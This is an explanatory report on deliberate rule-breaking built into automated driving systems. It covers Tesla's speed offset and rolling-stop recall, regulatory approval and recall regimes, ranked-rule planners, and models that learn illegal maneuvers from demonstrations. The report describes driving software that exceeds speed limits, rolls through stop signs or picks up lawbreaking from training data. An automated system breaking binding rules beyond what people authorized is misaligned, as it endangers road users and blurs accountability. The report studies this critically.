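# Who authorizes deliberate rule-breaking designed into autonomous systems

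## What is a designed deviation, and who could authorize one?

In the summer of 2026, a driver in the Netherlands could use a setting in a Tesla to let its driver-assistance software exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent, which means up to 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had approved the system with that setting in April. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, noted that the setting "enables intentional speeding" while it was considering whether to recognise the Dutch approval.

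A car that does 65 on that street is working as designed, because its makers foresaw the speeding and supplied the control for it. The speeding is a designed deviation, meaning a system's makers built in a departure from a legal or other binding rule, or knowingly left one available. Most documented examples involve cars, including a since-recalled Tesla feature that let them roll slowly through stop signs. But the definition covers any binding rule, such as a contract or an employer's security policy, and any system that acts without a person directing each step. Every designed deviation raises the questions of who had the authority to allow it, how large it may be, and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

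Cars also break rules by accident. If the cameras take a 50 sign for an 80, the software follows the wrong limit because of a perception error. In a software fault, the car detects the sign but fails to act on it properly. Tesla warns in its owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that in rare cases the car may not slow down or stop appropriately for a stop sign or a traffic light. Tesla knows that these failures happen but did not intend them. A usable test for a designed deviation is whether the car would still break the rule if every component worked as its engineers intended. It would with the setting Tesla calls the speed offset.

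The test works less well on habits that software picks up from people. Much recent driving software consists of neural networks that engineers train on recordings of human driving instead of writing each rule by hand. Human drivers speed and roll through stops, and a network can learn to do the same although no engineer asked for it. The habit becomes a designed deviation once the maker notices it and leaves it in. Anyone can see a percentage on a touchscreen, but outsiders can seldom tell whether the maker knew about a learned habit.

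Some features fall between these categories. Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta v12 Adds New Automatic Speed Setting* described an earlier Tesla setting that replaced the driver's fixed percentage with whatever speed the software determined to be "most natural" for the road and the traffic. Tesla chose to let the software depart from the limit, and that seems enough to make the deviation a designed one, even though a network calculated the amount and no engineer picked the speed for a particular street at a particular time.

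The distinction matters partly because designed deviations are decided in advance. A driver who crosses a double yellow line to get round a branch decides in a second or two. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an Atlantic essay by the philosopher Patrick Lin, argues that programmers have time to get such choices right and therefore bear more responsibility for bad outcomes. But in Lin's example, a car that stops abruptly at the branch because crossing the line is illegal may cause a crash behind it, and someone programmed that behavior too. The fact that a choice was made in advance is therefore a reason to find out who made it, but not by itself a reason to prefer strict obedience.

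### Who counts as the driver

How much responsibility the person in the car bears depends on what the software leaves that person to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). Nobody has deployed Level 5, and most disputes about designed deviations concern Levels 2 to 4.

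At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human constantly watches the road and corrects it when necessary. This is driver assistance, and Tesla's system is in this category despite its name. Levels 3 and up count as automated driving. At Level 3, the software drives in limited conditions, such as certain roads or traffic, and the human must take over when prompted. Level 4 software needs no human to keep it safe within the area and conditions its developer built it for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), Level 3 first reached private cars in 2021, and Level 4 carries passengers in taxi and ride-hailing services in cities including Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta.

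*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE terms, defines the boundary as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The word "expected" matters because SAE assigns roles by the design of the system, regardless of what the people in the car actually do. A driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is therefore still the driver and is neglecting the job. The levels also apply to individual features, so the person behind the wheel can change roles during a trip if the car offers a Level 2 function in town and a Level 3 function in a motorway jam.

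SAE's scale is engineering vocabulary, and legislatures and courts decide who is legally the driver. For driver assistance, the authorities also treat the human as the driver. RDW stresses that a car with Tesla's system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Tesla tells owners in the manual, "You are responsible for the speed of the vehicle at all times". So at Level 2 the human gets the speeding fine, even where the developer's software chose the speed.

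That allocation has critics. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, discussed an American driver who pointed at his dashboard when police stopped him for speeding. It complained that Tesla sells the car as self-driving but calls it only a driver aid when something goes wrong. The complaint is strong if the driver had no control over the margin, but much weaker if he set it himself. A Level 4 car has no supervising human to fine, so the law has to name somebody else, most obviously a company.

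### Permitting, tolerating and answering

Six parties have some claim to authority over a designed deviation. The legislature writes the traffic rules and can add exceptions, as many legislatures have for ambulances at red lights. A vehicle regulator controls which vehicles and functions may go on sale or stay in use, but normally has no power over the speed limit. Police and prosecutors choose which breaches to pursue. The developer determines what the software can do. A fleet operator, the company that runs a robotaxi service, decides where the cars work and under what instructions. The user chooses among the remaining settings.

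People often say that one of these parties "allows" speeding, which can mean three different things. Permitting a breach means changing its legal status in advance, so that the conduct is no longer an offence. Tolerating it means leaving the rule in place but choosing not to act on small violations. Answering for it means bearing the consequences afterwards, whether a fine, damages or a compulsory repair. In the Dutch case, RDW's approval of a function did not permit speeding, because it left every speed limit unchanged. A driver who used the full margin committed the same offence as one who reached that speed with the pedal.

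British police tolerate some speeding that remains unlawful. *My Car Broke the Law*, Philip Brown's post for the Michigan Technology Law Review, cites the police chiefs' council's rule of thumb of 10 percent of the limit plus two miles per hour. Police following it would normally leave a driver alone up to 35 mph in a 30 zone and up to 79 on a 70 mph road, though 34 in a 30 zone is still illegal. Brown discusses an idea then before the Law Commission, a law reform body, to give automated vehicles a permitted deviation of about the same size. This would change the legal position, because police can withdraw a tolerance at any time, whereas a maker can design vehicles around a permission. It might also change behavior, since software could routinely drive at the top of a margin that allows for imprecise instruments and wandering attention.

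Brown bases his argument for deciding in advance on liability. Suppose the only safe gap on a crowded highway requires an automated car to exceed the limit by one mile per hour. Under American tort law, he argues, a court would probably find the manufacturer negligent per se, meaning that breaking the safety rule itself establishes the lack of due care. A manufacturer that fears this will program the car never to exceed the limit, and the car may then brake hard in front of people who expected it to accelerate. Brown would rather have regulators settle which violations are appropriate than have courts decide after a crash and send manufacturers back to redesign. This is a good argument for narrow permissions where obedience is dangerous, but a much weaker one for a standing margin that a driver can use on an empty road.

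### Approval before sale and recall after it

Whether a regulator considers a designed deviation in advance depends heavily on where the maker sells the car. In the United States, no agency approves a new model before it goes on sale. Makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote mainly for cars with human drivers. The standards cover things like seat belts, airbags and door latches. None of them limits how far driving software may exceed a posted speed limit, so a maker can decide on its own to release a feature that does so.

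NHTSA acts later, when it can investigate and order or encourage a recall, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains. In a recall, the maker must notify owners and remedy the defect, now often through a software update. For behavior that no standard covers, the legal question is whether the feature poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Whether it breaks a traffic law is a separate question of state law.

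A regulator that acts after a deviation must first learn that it happened. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA says that before its 2021 order on crash reporting, it learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from the press, police referrals or voluntary company reports. Companies must now report specified crashes, but these reports miss deviations that don't end in a crash, such as a car speeding every day without incident.

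American law has a form of advance permission, the exemption. NHTSA may let a maker sell vehicles that fall short of a federal standard if the application meets one of four statutory grounds, such as the vehicle being at least as safe overall as one that complies, and if the exemption serves the public interest. Since June 2025 the agency has paired these exemptions with operating terms that it can revise as the software matures. But an exemption only lifts a rule about how the vehicle is built or performs, so an exempt car must still stop at stop signs. This may change somewhat, as NHTSA has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* describes plans for standards on how self-driving cars should behave on the road.

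The European Union puts the decision first. A maker needs type approval, permission from a public authority, before it may sell a vehicle or system. Ordinarily a national authority tests the product against common requirements. For technology that conflicts with those requirements a special procedure exists under Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation, and Traficom's account gives the steps:

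- The maker must demonstrate a level of safety at least equivalent to that of the existing rules.
- A national authority may then grant a provisional approval for its own territory, which other member states can choose to recognise.
- A committee of member states votes, by weighted qualified majority, on whether the European Commission may authorise the approval for the whole Union.
- If it does, the Commission adapts the legislation, which takes around two years, and the technology becomes open to every manufacturer.

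At the start of December 2026, the committee had not yet voted on Tesla's system. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, said in its *Q&A* (2026) that the vote might take place on December 15.

The developer still has a large role in this procedure, because it writes the request. Tesla's *Article 39* page lists the exemptions the company sought from the international rules for driver assistance, including one that would let the software adjust the maximum speed in certain cases. RDW tested the system for more than eighteen months before agreeing, and says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it continues to monitor the cars in use. Under type approval, unlike self-certification, a named authority examines the feature before the public encounters it. This does not guarantee a strict decision, since the version RDW first approved had the 50 percent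 margin.

### Ceiling, default and user choice

How far a car may exceed the speed limit depends on three decisions, each of which a different party can make. The ceiling is the largest deviation the system will carry out, whatever its user asks. The default is the deviation it applies when nobody has chosen one. The user choice is the deviation a person selects below the ceiling.

Tesla, the regulator and the driver had separate roles in the November 2026 changes to the European system. The maximum speed offset fell from 50 to 10 percent. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla requested the package of changes and the Dutch regulator RDW approved it. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 added in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the offset would return to zero each time the car starts, and that the other speed functions would stay off unless the driver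 turned them on. The driver could still choose any offset up to the maximum. These limits apply only to the software. A driver can still go faster by pressing the accelerator, in which case the deviation is the driver's own act.

In the United States, Tesla has made more of these decisions itself and has changed which ones it leaves to drivers. A writer for Electrek (2026) recalls choosing his own margin above the speed limit before version 14 of the software. After the update, Tesla's driving profiles, which set how assertively the car drives, determined that margin. Not a Tesla App reported that under version 12's automatic setting, the car would sometimes exceed even the driver's chosen maximum to keep up with traffic.

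The default is the easiest of the three to overlook, but it affects who is responsible. If the offset starts at zero on every trip, the car can speed because of it only if someone in the driver's seat raised it on that trip. If the default is above zero, the car can speed without anyone on board having decided that it should, because whoever set the default made that decision.

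## Why do engineers build in rule deviations, and how?

The usual argument for a built-in deviation starts with a street where strict obedience works badly, such as Lin's example of the branch beside the double yellow line. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) of Stanford University simulated a similar case, with an obstacle in front of a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When they programmed both lane boundaries as absolute limits, the car braked and stayed where it was, making the obstruction bigger for the next driver. When they penalized crossing a boundary instead, the car drove round the obstacle, using the other lane where passing was allowed and the shoulder where the other lane was too dangerous. Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments with an autonomous vehicle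 on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

Once a car is allowed to cross a line on the road, someone still has to decide how far, and the smallest breach isn't always the best one. In New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*, Thornton points out that a car can cross the line as little as possible by passing very close to the obstacle, but this is unpleasant for the person in the passenger seat. Leaving more room is more comfortable but breaks the law by more.

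A car can also break the law by driving too slowly. In November 2015, a police officer in California stopped one of Google's prototypes for holding up traffic. According to WGBH's *Google's traffic stop a crash course in self-driving concerns* (2015), the car was in a 35 mph zone, but Google had capped these prototypes at 25 mph to make them seem friendly. *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) cites the Californian rule the police relied on, which forbids driving so slowly that it blocks normal traffic, unless safety or the law requires it. Similarly, one article of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids both endangering and impeding other traffic. The episode shows that rules can conflict, but it is weak support for speeding, because Google could have solved the problem by letting the car drive at 35 mph.

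Prakken concludes that the law should guide an automated vehicle without fully governing it, because social convention and common sense sometimes outweigh a legal rule. His examples are passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming, and speeding slightly in a queue of cars that are all a little over the limit. Lin gives the example of a driver who speeds in an emergency. He also imagines a perfectly law-abiding car that would not drive itself in daylight because a headlight is broken.

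Another reason is predictability. People expect other drivers to behave roughly as people do, and Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely, which many never did. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman et al., 2021) cites a study by Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suspected this was partly because of where and when the cars stopped at intersections. This is probably the best evidence that unusual caution carries risks, though it concerns stopping and offers little evidence about speed. Predictability can also favor obeying the rules, since a car that sometimes runs red lights would surprise people who have come to expect automated cars to always stop.

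Customer demand is one reason to build in rule deviations, and the one companies have least cause to cite in a safety document. Gerdes and Thornton come close to citing it when they predict that a driver stuck behind a car doing exactly the speed limit in the left lane will be just as annoyed if the car is driving itself, and that public acceptance may suffer. They don't measure what buyers want, but a manufacturer that sells a setting for exceeding the limit presumably expects some customers to use it.

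In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating collision avoidance as a firm rule and traffic law as one cost among several, as human drivers appear to do. By 2023, after work with Ford, Gerdes had taken a much narrower view. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he held that an automated vehicle should break a traffic rule only when it must do so to avoid a collision, such as by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist when nothing is coming. He argued that courts already excuse such breaches, and that there is no legal basis for speeding just because everyone else does. Taken literally, his later principle would require a car behind a double-parked van to wait, since it can stop without hitting anything.

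### Keeping pace with traffic

The best-known statement of the traffic-flow argument came in August 2014, when Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's driverless car project, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. According to BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*, he said that driving more slowly than surrounding cars that were already speeding could be dangerous. ITS International's *Google's self-driving cars can 'exceed the speed limit to aid safety'* (2014) reports that he cited research supporting this, but does not name any. Britain's Department for Transport replied that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars.

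A flat 10 mph margin is strange because it lets a car exceed a 65 mph highway limit by 15 percent but a 25 mph limit by 40 percent on a residential street, where the people most at risk are on foot. Reed and colleagues reviewed the published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales and found a similar objection. Some respondents thought that no fixed number could be right, because each limit already reflects the dangers of its own road.

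Respondents to the same consultation distinguished fairly clearly between speeding out of necessity and speeding out of habit. Supporters of an exception described particular moments, such as finishing an overtaking manoeuvre before an oncoming car arrives, or slowing gently instead of braking hard where a lower limit begins. Some wanted to cap the time above the limit at five or ten seconds. Others wanted cars to match speeding traffic so that other drivers would not become frustrated and overtake dangerously. But nobody wanted cars to go markedly faster than the limit, and respondents would not support speeding merely because a passenger asked. Opponents said that a car that needs extra speed to finish a manoeuvre should not have started it, and that any tolerance would become the real limit.

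A car that speeds for ten seconds to complete an overtake takes a brief risk to escape a worse one. A car with a standing margin above the limit may speed for an entire twenty-minute trip, 120 times as long, mostly without any danger to escape. The argument for speeding to complete an overtake therefore gives little support to a standing margin.

For the twenty minutes, the standard evidence is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed from the effects of changes in speed limits. It relates crashes to the average speed of traffic on a road. For fatal crashes the exponent is about four:

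fatal crashes after / fatal crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)^4

The model predicts 1.1^4 = 1.46 times as many fatal crashes if traffic on a road becomes 10 percent faster, and 1.5^4 = 5.06 times as many if it becomes 50 percent faster.

Later estimates vary with the type of road. In 2009 Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, put the exponent for fatal crashes at about 3.5 overall, 4.1 on rural roads and motorways, and 2.6 on urban streets, with wide uncertainty for the urban figure. With an exponent of 2.6, traffic that is 10 percent faster has 1.28 times as many fatal crashes, and traffic that is 50 percent faster has 2.87 times as many. Elvik later favored an exponential curve, in which each additional km/h multiplies crashes by the same factor, so a 10 percent increase in speed matters more at 100 km/h than at 50. Reed and colleagues call speed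 a critical factor in both the risk and the severity of crashes, citing a 2019 paper by Elvik and three colleagues that gives estimates for individual drivers as well as for traffic as a whole.

None of these numbers measures the risk of one car with a speed offset. Suppose one car in fifty drives 50 percent faster than the rest. The average speed rises by 1 percent, and the model with exponent four predicts about 4 percent more fatal crashes on the road, but it doesn't separate out how much of the added danger comes from the one car. A 50 percent increase is also far larger than the changes in most of the underlying studies. Those studies covered human drivers, and software that reacts sooner than a person might be safer at the same speed, but we can't use the model to estimate by how much.

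However, a faster reaction only helps before the brakes go on. If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one at 50 km/h and the other at 75 km/h, the faster car is still going about 56 km/h when it reaches the spot where the slower one stops. Better sensors can change where braking begins, but not how speed affects braking distance.

Dolgov's argument about differences in speed has some support in older research. In 1964 David Solomon, an American highway researcher, published a study of main rural highways which found that drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile, while those driving much faster or much slower had more. If this U-shaped relationship is causal, a car that keeps to the limit among speeding cars is more likely to crash than one that matches their speed.

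There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Many slow vehicles in crashes are slow because they are turning or joining the road, and when other researchers removed turning vehicles from similar data in 1971, the slow side of the curve flattened considerably. Solomon also relied partly on drivers' own reports of their speed. In 1997 Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide compared cars in injury crashes with other cars passing the same places in 60 km/h zones. They found that the risk roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, and they found no added risk for cars below it. On that estimate, a car at 66 km/h, 10 percent over the limit, has a bit more than twice the risk of one at 60, a much steeper increase than the power model gives for traffic as a whole.

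Differences in speed still matter because they lead to overtaking and make collisions between two moving cars worse. But a car that speeds up to match fast drivers increases its difference from everyone else, including drivers who obey the limit, cyclists and pedestrians. The argument for matching traffic also gets weaker as automated cars become common. A small number of them must fit in with existing traffic, but once they make up much of the traffic, matching its speed would keep the average high.

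So the evidence supports Dolgov in a fairly narrow setting, perhaps a motorway where a much slower car would force others to brake and change lanes. Even there, the car could often move to the slow lane instead. Safety looks like a poor reason for a margin that applies on any street at any hour, and convenience is the more believable motive.

### Gates and settings

The simplest way to build a deviation is a gate, a piece of code that allows the breach only if certain conditions hold. Google's version, as Dolgov described it, let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph if surrounding cars were also exceeding it. Tesla's rolling stop required seven conditions to be true at once. An engineer wrote each condition down, a manager probably approved it, and an investigator can ask for the file to see which conditions were included and which were left out.

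Gates work well in narrow situations but become hard to manage when rules conflict in many combinations. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe listing every such conflict in advance as often intractable. Their planner still contains something like a gate. It requires a safe distance from the car in front, but waives this for about two seconds after another car cuts in, because the planner did not cause the gap to shrink.

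A user-set parameter, such as Tesla's speed offset, gives the person in the car part of the decision to deviate. The offset is a variable in the speed controller's code, and driving profiles group several such variables under one name. The maker and the user each choose part of the deviation, but an investigator can still tell who chose what.

Who decides to break a rule can depend on the method a company uses, as two descriptions of Google's cars show. According to the 2015 printing of *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars exceeded the speed limit when the operator commanded it, so a person in the car made the decision. In the 2016 text, Gerdes and Thornton wrote that Google had programmed its cars to exceed the limit if doing so increased safety, so the software applied a test that Google had written. A bystander would have seen the car travel at the same speed in either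 case.

### Ranked rules

Engineers rank rules by importance so that they don't have to write a separate exception for every situation. When the software cannot satisfy all the rules, it breaks the least important one it can, by as little as it can. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applied it to a car that had to reach its destination while following prioritised safety rules. According to the textbook *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), designers need a way to formally justify violations because nobody can guarantee that a vehicle will satisfy every rule under all conditions.

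*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebooks that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a formula that scores a possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. The rules are ranked by priority, but the ranking can be partial, so a regulator could set the important priorities and leave the rest to a developer.

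Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped van on a street with a solid center line. One rule requires a meter of clearance from the van, but the lane leaves room for only 30 centimeters. The road ahead is empty, so none of the four options causes a collision.

| Option | Still blocked (1 = yes) | Clearance missing | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 m | 0 m |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 m |
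| Cross the line a little | 0 | 0 m | 0.7 m |
| Swing wide | 0 | 0 m | 1.5 m |

Suppose the planner ranks its rules in this order: avoid collisions, don't stay blocked, keep clearance, stay in lane. It compares the options on the most important rule and moves down the list only to break ties. All four options tie on collisions. The second rule eliminates waiting, and the third eliminates squeezing past. The remaining two both cross the solid line, so the planner chooses the one that crosses by 0.7 meters over the wider swing that crosses by 1.5 meters.

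If the last two rules are swapped, the car squeezes past the van with 30 centimeters to spare, because that is the only moving option that stays in the lane. If "don't stay blocked" moves to the bottom of either list, the car waits. The path-search code, the street and the van are the same each time. Censi and colleagues showed the first two outcomes with nuTonomy's planner and a stationary vehicle.

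The ranking can also produce a bad choice. If the example includes an oncoming car, both options that cross the line end in a collision. Under the original order, the autonomous car then squeezes past the van, because staying blocked counts as worse than any loss of clearance. Most people would prefer it to wait for the oncoming car to pass and then pull out. A designer can add that option, or rank a minimum clearance above getting past the van, but only after anticipating the problem.

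The formula used to score violations of a rule matters as much as the rule's rank. Censi and colleagues offer two ways to score violations of a 45 km/h limit. One counts the time the car spends above the limit, and the other multiplies that time by the greatest excess. Lower scores are better. If a car can complete a pass with either ten seconds at 55 km/h or five seconds at 65 km/h, the faster pass scores better under the first formula, 5 against 10, but both score 100 under the second. An engineer who chose the first formula would have built a car that exceeds the limit by more in order to spend less time above it, possibly without intending to.

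In one of their experiments, the planner was driving at 9.5 meters per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 meters ahead, too close to stop for. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more distance to brake. When the team ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way, at a higher expected speed. Whoever chose that ranking accepted a harder impact to improve the car's position on liability.

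A small violation of a high-priority rule outweighs larger violations of lower-priority ones, which is often what designers want. In one scene in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), with two parked vehicles and two pedestrians, one path came slightly too close to a pedestrian, with a violation score of 0.01. The controller produced another path that kept the full distance but scored 0.124 for leaving the lane and 0.111 for driving too slowly. Because the rules included a minimum speed, a planner of this kind can break a rule by being cautious.

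Halder and colleagues rank twelve requirements. Avoiding collisions is near the top, making way for an ambulance is third, staying in lane is sixth, and keeping to a schedule is last. A car that follows this order leaves its lane to make way for an ambulance but not to arrive on time. The speed limit ranks above keeping up with traffic, the reverse of what Google described in 2014. The order is published in the paper, so anyone can object to it. Computation time is also less of an obstacle than it was. Across 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, Halder and colleagues' method took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan, against 4.9 seconds for the usual approach of solving one rule after another.

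Censi and colleagues said that national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion, and that engineers should not choose them. This is notable because they worked for a developer, nuTonomy, whose cars were already running on priorities that someone at the company had chosen. nuTonomy's list had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200. Apart from human safety at the top, they regarded the order of the groups as open to debate.

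Reed and colleagues, one of whom worked at Jaguar Land Rover, go further and want public bodies to define an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what a vehicle should achieve, with road safety first. The car would use it to calculate whether breaking a rule is better than obeying it. An international body such as the UN's road safety forum would design the framework, national ministries would set the values after public consultation, and an elected minister would be accountable for them. Manufacturers could still make their cars feel sporty or comfortable within those bounds, but users could not alter the function. The proposal covers only Level 3 and above, so it excludes driver assistance such as Tesla's.

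Reed and colleagues argue mainly from accountability. Without a public function, manufacturers decide which risks other road users bear, and two brands may decide differently. Reed and colleagues also reject an "ethical knob", a proposed control that would let passengers choose how far the car favors them over others. A passenger who picked the selfish setting might cause a pedestrian's death, and the manufacturer would still have to define what each setting meant. Developers told the researchers that they wanted clear guidance and would rather not make these decisions themselves.

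The weak point is the utility function. Reed and colleagues conceded in 2021 that nobody had supplied one, and they suggest that regulators can govern by utility functions without understanding them. The speed-limit example makes that hard to accept, because a minister could sincerely announce that cars must keep speeding to a minimum and then approve a formula that rewards short bursts of high speed. Public control over the goals would be meaningful only if regulators had people who could work through such formulas, or at least test their effects in simulation, which Reed and colleagues do recommend.

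### Habits learned from demonstrations

A system trained by imitation may have no list to inspect. Engineers record a demonstrator's driving, pair each camera image with what the demonstrator did next, and adjust a neural network until its steering and acceleration are close to the demonstrator's. The training score measures only how closely they match and doesn't include traffic law, so a network that copies an illegal maneuver scores better than one that corrects it.

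Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model on about 20,000 images from a driving simulator and checked its choices against three provisions of Britain's Highway Code. The model always complied on speed in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends, but only 43.6 percent of the time on icy roads. The researchers attributed the icy-road result to training demonstrations that did not always follow the rules. When the car had to give way to pedestrians, the model never began to slow down as required.

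This experiment shows the mechanism in a setting where the source is easy to trace, but the demonstrator was a scripted program, so the experiment does not show that cars pick up bad habits from people. Presumably the script had no instruction to slow down enough for ice, and its author may never have thought about it. With recordings from thousands of human drivers, there would be no script to inspect. The Highway Code only advises drivers to adapt their speed to conditions, so the 43.6 percent partly depends on the numerical thresholds the researchers chose.

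Other failures come more from missing information about the rules than from habit. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested driving planners on simulated scenes built around 34 traffic signs. To pass, a planner had to obey the sign and reach its destination. Eight standard planners passed in 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases. They had no explicit access to the rules, and only one, PlanT-2, had learned by imitation. Its score rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent after the researchers retrained it on examples of lawful driving and gave it the signs as input. When they hid the identity of the signs, its score on a matched sample fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent, which shows that the retrained planner was using them.

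The usual measures of driving quality did little to reveal whether a planner would obey the sign. Among the standard planners, CaRL reached its destination most often, in 73.7 percent of runs, but had the lowest score once obeying the sign was also counted. In scenes with a short forbidden route and a longer legal one, the standard planners almost never passed.

The method therefore affects how easily an investigator can trace who authorized a breach. If a car with a gate rolls through a stop sign, the investigator can find the condition that allowed it and the people who approved that condition. If the car has a speed offset, the investigator can learn from the log who set it and from the design files who set the maximum. If a learned planner does the same thing, there may be no decision to find, because the engineers chose the recordings and the training score, and the breach resulted from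 the combination. The maker can still be responsible for the product, but nobody has authorized this behavior until someone measures it and decides to keep it.

Measuring a model's rule-breaking also lets engineers correct it, and how far they correct it is again a person's decision. Dagda and colleagues gave their model a second round of training that rewarded compliance with the rules they had encoded. Compliance on ice rose to 100 percent and overall compliance from 92.9 to 97.6 percent, although following distance remained a problem. The tests covered only short predicted movements in recorded scenes, so they don't show whether the corrected model can complete a drive. The new training score rewarded obeying the rules and penalized departing from the demonstrator's driving, with equal weight on each. In a commercial car, whoever sets those weights would be deciding how much of the demonstrator's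 lawbreaking to keep.

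## What did the US rolling-stop recall decide?

At an American all-way stop, every road entering the intersection has a stop sign, and every driver must halt completely before going on. For a while, Tesla's driver-assistance software, then named Full Self-Driving (Beta), could take some cars through without stopping, at up to 5.6 mph, if the intersection looked clear. On January 27, 2022, Tesla reported this "rolling stop" to NHTSA as a safety defect and recalled 53,822 vehicles.

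Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) is useful because the company had to explain in writing how its designed deviation worked. Tesla estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, since they all ran the same feature, whereas a badly made part may affect only a few of the cars in a recall. The 5.6 mph figure was probably chosen as a round number in metric units, since it equals 2.5 meters per second, or 9 km/h.

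### The seven conditions

A car rolled through only if all of these conditions held:

1. The function was on in the software's profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was traveling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
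7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

These conditions are fairly restrictive, but conditions four to six depend on the words "relevant", "near" and "sufficient", and Tesla's report gives no numbers for them. Somebody at the company must have decided how close a cyclist had to be to count as "near". None of the conditions concerns the road surface, so as written they could allow a rolling stop on ice.

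In its report, Tesla said it introduced the feature in a software release on October 20, 2020. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* cites the same report but gives October 2021. The Associated Press wrote "Oct. 20" without a year, which a reader in February 2022 would naturally have taken to mean October 2021.

The 2020 date fits the other evidence. The first affected version number starts with 2020, and Engadget's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta releases to some drivers on October 20th* (2020) quoted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announcing the first limited release for that day. Tesla added the profiles that let drivers control behaviors "like rolling stops" a year later, according to the release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.36.5.2 Software Update* (2021), published on October 23.

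So the software apparently had the function for a year before drivers had a profile that controlled it. Tesla's report doesn't explain how the first condition applied during that year, when the profile setting it requires didn't exist. Perhaps an earlier switch served the same purpose, or perhaps the first cars had to meet only the other six conditions to roll through a stop.

The profiles also make it hard to say that drivers authorized the rolling stops. Tesla offered three: Chill, Average and Assertive. In its descriptions, which the electric-car site InsideEVs reproduced, both Average and Assertive "may perform rolling stops". A driver who picked Average for its medium following distance also got the illegal maneuver, and the seven conditions became public only with the recall.

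### What NHTSA could rule on

Stop-sign rules are state law. California's is section 22450 of its Vehicle Code, and *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, an early study of drivers at stop signs, used it as a test case partly because the sign's instruction is so plain. Under the federal Safety Act, NHTSA can act against a feature like this one only if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it applies the act to automated driving. It treats software and software updates as vehicle equipment and counts design faults as defects. The agency normally relies on a record of failures in use to show a defect. But when engineers already know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA holds that a defect exists even if no failure has occurred yet.

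Whether the risk is unreasonable is a separate question that depends on future harm. In general, the defect must be likely to cause more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. But for a sufficiently serious hazard, even an "exceedingly small" number can be enough. The bulletin takes that phrase from a 1977 court decision about carburetors that caused engine fires. Tesla's statement that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths from rolling stops therefore didn't settle whether the risk was unreasonable.

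A deliberate design can count as a defect, though the word fits awkwardly when the car was doing what its engineers wanted. NHTSA told the trade publication Fierce Electronics in an email that the prohibited defects include "intentional design choices that are unsafe", so a maker can't defend a feature by showing that it meant to build it. The agency still has to show that the design is unsafe, which it could be even if it breaks no traffic rule. A breach of state law is at most evidence of that, because a feature could break a rule without adding much danger.

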